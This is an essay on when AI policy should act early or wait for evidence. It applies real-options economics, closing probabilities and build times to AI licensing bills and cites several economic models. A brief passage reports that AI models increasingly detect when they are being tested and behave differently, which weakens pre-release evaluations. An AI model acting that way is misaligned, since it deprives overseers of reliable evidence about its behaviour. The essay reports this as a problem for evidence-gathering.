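# Acting Early or Waiting to Learn in AI Policy When Opportunities Are Closing

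## The choice between committing now and waiting for evidence

Governments and AI companies make AI policy without knowing how capable AI systems will become, how soon, or who will gain most from them. Much of the disagreement over AI policy is therefore about timing. A government that waits will be able to predict the technology better, but by then some of the measures it could have taken may be unavailable or ineffective. Companies at the frontier (those building the most capable systems) face a smaller version of the same choice when they decide how long to test a model before releasing it or using it to build the next one.

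### A licence to train

In September 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the United States Congress, where it is still in committee. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban "superintelligent" AI outright and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and model reviews in place. Developers would then need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

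Suppose a government is deciding only on the licence, not the outright ban, and must either adopt it now or revisit it in two years.

In two years the government would know a good deal more. It would have seen whether AI progress slowed down, kept its pace or sped up. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, considers all three plausible between now and 2030. The government would also have some experience of lighter rules, such as California's transparency law for frontier developers, which the report considered too recent to assess. And it would know whether regulators can still use training compute to identify what a licence should cover. Compute is the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Developers can now make a model more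 capable by letting it run for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

A government that waits to license AI developers might lose some of its options. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it after release, and a licensing requirement that starts in 2029 would come too late for a model published in 2027. The regulator might also face far more developers. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of applicants small, but any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach over time. The government might also no longer have the votes to pass the measure. Even after a vote, the regulator has to hire experts and write test criteria before it can refuse anyone a licence. This delay between the decision and its effect is the measure's build time. If the build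 time is two years, a government that waits two years to decide will have no working licensing system for four.

Deciding whether to wait means weighing option value against the closing probability. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. The closing probability, written *h* in formulas, is the chance that a measure stops being available or effective while one waits.

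### What the right policy depends on

A lead is the time a rival would need to match the leader's present AI capability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists among its provisions a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successor. If American developers have a lead of twelve months over rivals who do not wait, they can sit through about four waits of 90 days before the rivals draw level. If the lead is two months, a single wait uses it up, and the rule makes sense only if the rivals accept it too or if the added safety is worth falling behind. (This arithmetic assumes that every day of waiting costs a full day of progress. It probably costs less, since researchers would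 have other work to do.)

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The concern is that AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement. If this transition takes ten years, a legislature can watch it begin, pass a licensing law and amend that law twice. If it takes six months, a bill drafted at the start will pass only after the transition is over, and the only useful powers will be those officials already hold. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years, so even a fairly gradual takeoff could finish before an ordinary bill becomes law.

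The offence–defence balance is whether a given AI capability helps attackers or defenders more. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, cites reporting that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws previously unknown to the software's makers. If defenders can repair such flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, a licensing requirement that delays the model's release leaves everyone exposed for longer, and the better policy is to give it to many defenders quickly. If attackers are faster, the delay protects people. The US government acted without a settled answer to this question. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 and forced the company to remove them from public access.

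A commitment is a policy step that is hard to undo, such as a law, an export ban, a treaty or a pause. How hard depends on the drafting. An earlier American bill covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could bring it into force, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The pause in the newer Sanders–Casar bill starts at 10²⁵ operations, if Landes's account in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* is right. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the head of the new department could change this threshold as the technology advances. The newer bill is much harsher, but officials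 could correct its threshold more easily. They would also have more unsupervised power, which is the usual objection to flexible drafting.

Some commitments work only through a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that few suppliers control, which lets them deny others access. The standard example is the manufacture of advanced AI chips. A training licence also relies on this chokepoint, because a government can more easily find an unlicensed developer that has to buy thousands of chips from a few sellers. Researchers have begun to experiment with spreading training across many separate sites, which would weaken the chokepoint if it succeeds.

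Every commitment also needs a policy window, a period when a measure has enough political support for a government to adopt it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin treats the two-year term of the US Congress elected in November 2026 as such a window, though a narrow one, since the president opposes binding AI rules and can veto them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

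This problem is not unique to AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known statement of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) discusses the passage.

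Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Later generations knew about both but had a far harder time changing anything, because other technologies had grown up around the car and would have had to change with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that control also becomes harder politically, because companies and other groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and resist.

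Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help, so he advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. With such decisions, one can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo the harm at little expense. He admitted that this flexibility is usually expensive. Croy's main objection is that someone who can predict nothing cannot tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy concludes that following Collingridge's advice requires some ability to predict, which people usually have. The likely effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908.

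A government in 2026 cannot predict what the next generation of AI models will do, but it knows a fair amount about how cyberattacks spread and how epidemics kill, and it can use that knowledge to judge some measures. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes a similar point from the record of environmental and safety regulation. Societies have done well when a new technology caused harm in familiar ways. They have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where a modest number of competent operators run the dangerous equipment and can build in several layers of precaution. They have struggled with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. Frontier AI seems to belong in both of the last two groups. A few companies train the models in large data centres, which is a little like the nuclear case, but millions of people then use them for purposes that no one listed in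 advance. If so, a licence on training is more likely to work than a licence on use, as long as training stays concentrated.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma", and theirs is the version that AI policymakers now cite most readily. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

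Bengio and colleagues' argument overlaps heavily with Collingridge's, but they focus on a different consequence of delay. Collingridge worried that control would become harder. Bengio and colleagues worry about harm that occurs during the wait, which could happen even if control stayed easy. They also have specific reasons to expect the evidence to come slowly. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Developers keep much of what they know private, and some run internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can examine.

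Their own assessment shows how quickly such evidence becomes outdated. It covers research from before December 2025 and does not settle whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity. By April 2026, Anthropic had announced Mythos, and governments were arguing over a capability the assessment could not have covered.

Evidence also has to persuade policymakers. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that governments tend to allow too much fishing. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can take without ruining the stock, and those who profit from fishing press governments to accept optimistic estimates. An AI industry with a great deal of money at stake could likewise press for optimistic interpretations of the evidence, and two more years of ambiguous data would give it plenty of results to cite.

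### What people mean by waiting

"Wait" can describe quite different courses of action, and the arguments about delay do not bear on them equally.

Doing nothing means leaving AI to existing law and learning only from accidents and court cases. Winter and Bullock connect this position with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who wants government to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. But a legislature that does nothing may not get a free market. The Center for American Progress argued in August 2026 that the export controls on Anthropic's models had already turned a voluntary arrangement for new releases into de facto licensing. If Congress waits two years, American developers may spend that time under a licensing system that has no basis in a statute written for it.

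Governments can learn faster by actively gathering evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, recommends that policymakers make frontier developers more transparent and set up reporting that generates evidence. This can take little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that one American reporting rule, which the government proposed and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. But reports alone do not shorten the build time, because a government convinced by two years of reports would still have to recruit inspectors.

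Preparing means creating the staff, testing facilities and legal powers that a later decision would need, while leaving that decision open. A June 2026 draft bill combined this with gathering evidence. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, would develop standards, study national security risks and license independent auditors to check developers' compliance with transparency rules. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years. A measure that gives the federal government more time can therefore be a commitment for California, which would lose its own chance to act in those years.

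### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

People who want action now argue first from the speed of AI progress. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that AI models needed only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Political institutions move more slowly. He therefore wants mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. When growth is exponential, the evidence that would convince a reluctant legislature tends to arrive late. Winter and Bullock, who themselves oppose strict rules for now, recall the epidemiologists who in early 2020 played down COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. Building a competent regulator also takes years, so a government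 that starts only when the danger is plain will miss the period in which a moderate response could have worked. Acting too late is also harder to correct than acting too early, because a legislature can repeal a licensing law it regrets, though slowly and after some harm, but nobody can recall an open-weight model or reverse a catastrophe.

The case for waiting rests on regulators' record of bad guesses. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model that a law with that threshold would not have covered. The final training run of its base model apparently cost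 less than $6 million, excluding earlier research.

Current proposals may be no easier to target precisely. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a company is engaging in recursive self-improvement when a coding agent improves its training pipeline. He doubts that anyone can say what a ban would prohibit without an enforceable definition. Lorica discloses that he thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but his question about what a ban would cover does not depend on that view.

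Bad rules also last, because agencies and companies organise themselves around them, and the people they harm can be hard to see. Winter and Bullock give a sympathetic account of the argument that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept clean energy off the market and so caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, however, counts the nuclear industry among the successes of risk management. Winter and Bullock also think that restraint at home may add little safety, since AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

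## How to calculate what waiting is worth

Economists have weighed early action against delay since the 1970s, first for wild land and roads and later for factories and pollution. Their methods separate the disagreement over when to act on AI into a few quantities. We can then calculate how large each would have to be to change the decision, without first settling how dangerous AI is.

### Option value

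Suppose a government can either preserve a forest or build on it. Building is worth 10. Preservation will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal odds, and the government will learn which next year. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so a standard cost-benefit analysis favours building. But if the government waits a year, it can build if preservation turns out to be worth 0 and preserve the forest if it turns out to be worth 18, which is worth 14 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than building today (the option value), minus whatever the government loses by building a year late.

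The numbers are invented, but Arrow and Fisher (1974) made the same argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* about developing natural land. Henry (1974) made it independently in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* about a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about average results.

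Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) became the standard treatment of what economists call "real options" in business decisions. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) identifies two properties that make waiting valuable to a firm: it cannot recover the money once spent, and it can delay the spending. The resulting rule, given in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), is to invest only when waiting would cost more than the firm expects to gain from new information. A licence to train AI models largely has the first property, but it is much less certain whether it has the second, and for how long.

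### Two irreversibilities

In the forest and ring road examples, the irreversible step is to act, but doing nothing can be irreversible too. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes lakes where pollution has caused heavy algae growth. The trout may recover after some years if the pollution stops early, but if it stops late, they may never come back, even in clean water, because another species has taken their place.

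*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) includes two kinds of irreversibility in one calculation. A policy's sunk costs, such as the scrubbers a power station must install, favour waiting, while the possibility of permanent environmental damage favours acting early. For an AI licence, the sunk costs would include compliance systems and research that developers abandoned. The permanent damage would include harm from a model that nobody can withdraw.

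His simplest model has two dates, now and ten years from now. An industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and 2% of the accumulated stock disappears naturally every year. The government can end the emissions for $2 billion, which it cannot get back. In ten years everyone will learn whether the harm is really $10 or $30 per ton, the two being equally likely. The discount rate is 4%.

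Ending the emissions today would prevent harm with a present value of $2.5 billion, so spending the $2 billion is worthwhile under a standard analysis. Pindyck compares ending them now with waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the harm turns out to be $30.

Waiting saves $1.330 billion, because the government keeps its money for now and has only an even chance of spending it later. It also causes $1.243 billion in harm. Ten more years of emissions account for $0.824 billion, and the other $0.419 billion is the expected harm from emissions that continue permanently if the government learns that the harm is low and never acts. Waiting is therefore worth $87 million more than acting now, a margin narrow enough that a small change in the assumptions can reverse the result.

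| Pindyck's assumptions | Waiting saves ($bn) | Waiting costs ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant disappears at 1% a year, not 2% | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Government can recover 90% of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
| Harm will be $0 or $40, not $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

Waiting does more lasting damage when the pollutant lingers. The government risks little by moving early if it can recover most of its spending, and under Pindyck's formula it should move early once it can recover about three-quarters of that spending.

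In the last row, the argument for waiting is stronger even though the worst case is worse. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", adapting an idea from Bernanke. If the harm turns out to be high, the government ends up with the policy whether or not it waited. Waiting lets it avoid spending $2 billion if the problem turns out to be minor, and the more minor the problem, the more it gains by waiting. As long as the average stays the same, the size of the bad outcome does not affect the timing.

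Anyone who worries about AI catastrophes has reason to be suspicious of this principle. It works because the model sets the closing probability to zero, so the government can always adopt the policy in year ten, at the same price and with the same effect.

Fisher and Hanemann consider the opposite extreme. They call a period "critical" if a government that does not act during it expects that acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever it learns. Later information then has no value to a government that waited, because the information cannot change any decision. A period can be critical even if acting later remains physically and legally possible. For example, a legislature can pass a licensing law at any time, but the critical period has ended if the models the law was meant to stop are already public.

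### Adding a closing probability

Most AI measures probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and a small model can cover the range. A danger is real with probability *p*. If the government acts now, the measure brings a net benefit *B* if the danger is real and a net loss *C* if it is not. If the government waits, it learns whether the danger is real before it has to decide again, but with probability *h* the measure is no longer available by then. If the measure is still available, the government adopts it only if the danger is real and gets *B* − *L*, where *L* is the benefit lost through delay. Doing nothing counts as zero.

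Acting now is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

Waiting is worth (1 − *h*)*p*(*B* − *L*).

Setting the value of waiting above the value of acting and rearranging, one finds that waiting is better only if

(1 − *p*)*C* > *p*[*hB* + (1 − *h*)*L*].

The left side is the expected loss from acting on a false alarm, and the right side is the expected loss from being late. If the danger is real, a government that waited loses the measure's whole benefit if the measure is no longer available, and only *L* if it still is. So a government should wait if it expects to lose more from acting on a false alarm than from being late.

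When *h* is zero, *B* drops out and only *L* remains on the right, which is the good news principle again. If *h* is positive, *B* stays in, so the size of a possible catastrophe affects the timing to the extent that the government might lose its chance to prevent it.

Take *p* = 0.4, *B* = 100, *C* = 30 and *L* = 10. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for AI. Acting now is worth 40 − 18 = 22. Waiting is worth 36(1 − *h*), which is more than 22 as long as *h* is below about 39%. Over a two-year wait, that threshold equals about a 22% chance of closing each year.

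| Change to the base case | Acting now | Waiting | Waiting loses once *h* exceeds | Same limit per year, over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 36(1 − *h*) | 39% | 22% |
| Evidence arrives only half the time | 22 | 27(1 − *h*) | 19% | 10% |
| Government can withdraw a needless policy at a total cost of 10 | 34 | 36(1 − *h*) | 6% | 3% |
| Benefit is 1,000, not 100 | 382 | 396(1 − *h*) | 4% | 2% |

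The government in the second row has a 50% chance of learning nothing. In that case it would still face 40% odds and would act anyway, later than it could have, for an expected value of 18. If it does learn, the expected value is 36, so the expected value of waiting is the average of the two, 27. Someone who recommends waiting therefore needs a reason to think the evidence will come.

The third row assumes that the legislature withdraws the policy once the danger proves unreal. But bad rules often survive, as people who want to wait point out. If the legislature withdraws a needless policy only half the time, and otherwise bears the full cost of 30, the limit rises from 6% to 22%. A clause that makes a law expire unless renewed could therefore strengthen the case for early action more than a promise to review the law.

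The decision also depends on *p*, the probability of danger. With the other base numbers unchanged, acting now is worth less than doing nothing if *p* is below about 23%, so waiting is right however quickly the opportunity to adopt the measure is closing. If *p* is above 75%, acting now is right even if that opportunity will never close. The speed of closing therefore matters only to people who put the probability of danger between those two figures.

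Real governments can also act at any time, not just on two fixed dates. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, covers this case for a harm whose size keeps changing unpredictably. A government should act only when the expected benefit is at least some multiple of the cost, and that multiple grows with the uncertainty. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the harm and fluctuations of 20% a year, the multiple in his formula is 2. He does not include a closing probability, but a steady closing rate has the same effect as adding to the rate at which the government discounts its option. At a closing rate of 20% a year, the multiple falls to about 1.3, so the government should still require a margin before it commits, but a much smaller one.

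### The effect of build time

In the example so far, the policy takes effect as soon as the government adopts it. Suppose instead that measures take time to build and that the danger, if real, begins three years from now. If a measure takes one year to build, the government can wait two years to decide and still have it ready in time. If it takes three years, the government has to decide today to have it ready, and waiting two years would leave two years without protection.

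In the model, this means a larger *L*. Raising *L* to 40 in the base case lowers the limit on *h* from 39% to about 8%. Once *L* exceeds 45, acting now is better even if the measure never closes.

Research on business investment has produced a related result. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange's "Investment Lags" (1996) is the usual reference. "Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice" (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) reaches a similar conclusion about timing with a more detailed model, in which an electric utility must meet unpredictable demand and pays a penalty for any shortage. If a new plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty about demand leads the utility to postpone it, which is the ordinary real-options result. If a plant takes eight years, uncertainty hardly affects the timing, and for plausible values it makes the utility build slightly earlier. The intuition is that a utility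 that waits for proof of rising demand may then face shortages for eight years.

*Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) solves a modified version of the 1996 model exactly. It shows that uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short, but that more uncertainty encourages investment over some range of uncertainty when the lag is long enough. That range widens as the lag grows.

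A long build time takes away much of the usual reason to wait, but the reversal in the utility's case is too small to make uncertainty a strong reason to hurry. A new licensing agency takes years to staff, so it is closer to the eight-year power station than to the one-year one. A simple reporting rule is closer to the one-year station, so a government can postpone it with less risk.

A government can also keep learning while it builds, and cancel a measure before it takes effect if the news is good. This lowers *C*, so the government loses less by starting early.

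### The real-options argument against AI bills

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses real options theory to argue against passing AI bills. He thinks waiting is often the best response when technology changes faster than the law. He argues that a regulator with unused authority holds something like a financial option, because it can act now or keep that authority until it knows more. He concludes that the value of a new rule should include its effect on future flexibility as well as its immediate costs and benefits.

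This use of the theory is fair, within limits. If a bad AI law is hard to repeal, a legislature that acts early gives up the chance to learn more before committing, and a standard cost-benefit analysis would leave out the value of that chance.

But Rinehart never considers that the option might expire. Financial options do, and their holders can lose out by waiting even before then. Someone who holds an option to buy a share receives none of the dividends paid in the meantime, so it sometimes makes sense to buy the share early. The missed dividends correspond to *L* and the expiry to *h*. The theory leads almost automatically to waiting if both are left out, but when they are included, the result depends on numbers that Rinehart does not give. In the base case, his conclusion holds as long as *h* is below 39%.

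His reply to people who say the risks are too great to wait is that governments already have tools, including more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. This is a better argument than the one about options. If existing law already handles half the danger, a new law brings a benefit of 50 instead of 100, and the limit on *h* in the base case rises from 39% to about 88%, so waiting would be right for nearly any measure.

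Existing law handles some dangers better than others. Someone treated unfairly by a hiring algorithm can sue, and a court can award damages. But a product recall does nothing about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied, and a lawsuit over an engineered epidemic would come after the harm was done. For existential risks, Rinehart argues that detection is more important than prevention. That is true only if someone can still act on what they detect, so it too depends on a low *h* and a small *L*.

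Rinehart also mentions a cost of waiting that the model above leaves out, which is that companies don't know what rules they will face while the regulator keeps its options open. Companies often want clear rules because these reduce their legal risk. If two years of uncertainty cost 5 whether or not the danger is real, the limit in the base case falls from 39% to 25%. Rinehart does not think this cost justifies hasty state laws, which could leave companies worse off than before.

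Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, start from the same theory but lean toward regulation. Because AI might do near-existential harm, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution. They treat regulation as an investment with built-in options: a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon a rule as evidence comes in. Rinehart thinks a government stays flexible by not having a rule, whereas Gibson and Tang think it does so by having a rule it can change. Which view is right depends on how hard the particular rule would be to withdraw and how soon the chance to adopt it will pass.

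Rinehart's advice fits some AI bills better than others. It may be sound for bills on hiring software, which a legislature could probably regulate about as well in 2029 as in 2027. It is much weaker for a rule on releasing open-weight models, because once a model has been released, it is too late to decide whether it should be.

### What the model omits

The model uses a single *h* for the chance that a measure closes, but that chance may depend on whether the danger is real. Only the probability in the dangerous case matters, since waiting yields nothing in the other case, whether or not the measure closes. Suppose the chance is 55% if the danger is real, because progress is then fast, and 5% if it is not. The government should act because 55% is above the limit of 39%, even though the average with *p* = 0.4 is only 25%. A real danger could also make the measure less likely to close, if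 it causes visible accidents that increase political support.

Nobody in the model reacts to what the government does. Maioli (2005), in *The Impact of Market Structure and Irreversibility on Investment under Uncertainty*, notes that economists had begun to merge real-options theory with game theory because a firm that waits may find that a competitor has moved first. With AI, reactions could change every term in the model. Rivals might copy a licensing rule, which would raise *B*, or use the delay to catch up, which would lower it. A country cut off from supplies at a chokepoint has more reason to produce its own, so using such a measure may make it less effective. If two governments each wait for the other to try a policy, neither learns how well it works.

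The calculation also assumes that the government must choose between a complete policy and nothing. Pindyck's 2001 paper lets the government cut emissions partway, at a cost per ton that rises as the cuts get deeper. When even the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate, waiting is better by $68 million. When the first ton costs $1,000, a partial cut now is better than waiting by $76 million. By the same reasoning, a government that should wait before adopting a full AI licence might do well to adopt the licence's cheapest parts now.

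In the model, evidence arrives regardless of what the government decides. But some things can be learned only by trying them. Crouzet and Eberly observe, for example, that drug companies cannot find out whether a drug works without running trials.

The hardest problem is that officials may be unable to put a number on *p* or *h*. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and it can change some of the results above. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, studies an investor who does not know the odds and plans for the least favourable ones. If her payoff is a single sum that she expects to grow, a delay before the project starts working makes her invest earlier. So does not knowing the odds, because investing ends her exposure to them. But when both are present and either is large enough, she invests later than the standard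 theory recommends, because she remains exposed during the delay. A long build time is therefore a less reliable argument for early action when nobody knows the odds.

Planning for the worst does not settle the choice either, because two cautious rules can lead to opposite choices. Suppose officials can say only that *p* is between 0.2 and 0.6, and that *h* is 40%. If they compare the lowest expected value of each option, waiting is better, at 10.8 against −4 for acting. If they compare the largest expected loss from choosing wrongly, acting is better, because the loss from a false alarm is at most 24 and the loss from being late is up to 27.6.

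Gibson and Tang include break-even analysis among the methods for such cases. Officials calculate the value of *h* at which their decision would change, then judge whether the actual value is probably above or below it, instead of estimating *h* itself. In the base case, knowing only that *h* is between 45% and 80% is enough to decide, but an official who puts it between 20% and 60% would have to look more closely at how the particular measure might close.

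## What waiting teaches, and how quickly

Waiting is better than acting now only if it is likely enough to show whether the danger is real. In the base case above, the chance of learning this must be above about 22%, even when the measure is certain to stay available. If there is a 20% chance that the measure will no longer be available, the chance of learning must be above 53%.

Economists who model how a society learns about a risky technology disagree about whether the evidence comes with time or only with use. Their advice depends on which view they take.

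### Slow adoption as a way to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses in many sectors at once, which they call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random date, so each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come. When it arrives, every sector using the technology does harm in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of these sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots after discovering that students learn less with them.

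A planner who wants the most output, net of harm, should move a sector to the new technology once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the sector's gain this year, which is its output with the new technology (αQ_N) minus its output with the old (Q_O). The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The brackets contain the loss from being stuck for good, which is the old output that the sector gives up plus the amount by which the harm (δ per unit of capability) exceeds the new technology's output. The planner discounts each part at ρ minus the growth rate g of the technology concerned.

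As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the inequality holds in more sectors, starting with those where misuse would do the least harm. Adoption is slow at first and accelerates once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Surprisingly, faster growth of the new technology eventually calls for slower adoption. Harm grows with capability, so a sector stuck with a fast-improving technology does more damage every year. A short delay also matters less, because more of the technology's benefits lie in the distant future.

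The values in Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example are assumed, not measured. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. Solving their condition year by year shows that adoption of the faster-growing technology should start earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, and then proceed more slowly. Two years without a disaster lower the probability that one is coming only from 20% to about 18%, so a legislature that believed these numbers would expect to learn very little from a two-year wait.

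In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner waits by holding the technology back. A legislature that postpones a law instead leaves adoption to companies, which in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. Gradual adoption therefore requires a policy from the start, such as a tax on use that differs between sectors, or a temporary ban where misuse would do the most damage.

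Some changes to the assumptions would reverse the result. If the technology were still worth using after a disaster, faster growth could be a reason to adopt it sooner. Faster adoption could also be right if regulation prevented misuse. The planner is assumed to have no rivals, so it never loses a lead by holding back. Evidence is also assumed to arrive at the same pace whether everyone or nobody uses the technology. This last assumption has drawn the most direct reply.

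### Harms that appear only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) contrasts learning by doing with "lab learning", which is learning without adoption. The paper is mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, not extinction.

His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit in each period, but harmful AI also does damage that exceeds the benefit. With learning by doing, the chance of discovering the harm equals the level of use, so 30% adoption gives a 30% chance and full adoption makes discovery certain. With lab learning, tests have a fixed chance of finding the harm however many people use the AI.

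Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, the damage from harmful AI is 3, the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, and tests find half of all harms. The table gives the share of full use that a regulator should allow in the first period under Gans's model. (The figures come from his equations for expected value, because the draft's formula for one of the limits has a wrong sign.)

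| Chance that the AI is harmful | No learning | Tests, reversible use | Tests, irreversible use | Learning by doing, reversible use | Learning by doing, irreversible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At a 35% chance of harm, the expected damage of 1.05 slightly exceeds the benefit, so a regulator who could learn nothing would keep the AI off the market. If use is reversible and reveals the harm, the regulator should allow full use at once. The regulator then loses 0.05 on average in the first period and has a 65% chance of learning that the AI is safe. Delaying would teach the regulator nothing. If use is irreversible, the regulator should allow a little under half of full use.

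A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, so this kind of release is close to the reversible case, while publishing a model's weights is close to the irreversible one. Gans's argument for quick adoption therefore supports releasing a model through a company's servers first much more strongly than it supports publishing the weights.

The result also depends on the damage being modest. If use is reversible and the damage is 3, a regulator should allow the AI as long as the chance of harm is below about 49%. If the damage were 300, that limit would fall to 0.6%, because the regulator would learn about the harm only after a catastrophe had happened. Learning by doing also fails if the harm takes longer to appear than the regulator expects.

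Better tests would weaken Gans's case as well. He thinks tests work best when the thing tested behaves the same way in the laboratory as outside it, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the thing tested. For instance, a test might show that generative AI makes students lazier in the short run but miss the new ways of learning they later find. AI models also now sometimes detect that they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues report, which makes laboratory evidence less reliable in a way Gans did not consider.

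### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In both of these models, the regulator knows as much as the companies do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) instead assumes that a developer learns privately as it scales up a technology, and that the regulator does not know what the developer will learn or how fast. The paper looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns.

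The main danger is "weak optimism", in which a developer that sees no disaster grows slightly more confident, enough to continue, although society would prefer to stop given the same information. A tax that rises steadily with development can fail badly here, because the developer's confidence may grow just enough to make each further step worth the tax. A hard cap prevents this, but below the cap the developer should pay nothing extra for going further, so that it remains free to respond to what it learns.

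*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. It assumes that the technology is either beneficial or harmful and that nobody can scale it back down. Information comes both from scaling the technology up and from the passage of time, and some side effects become visible only after enough of both. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because others bear part of the harm or the developer captures an outsized share of the gains.

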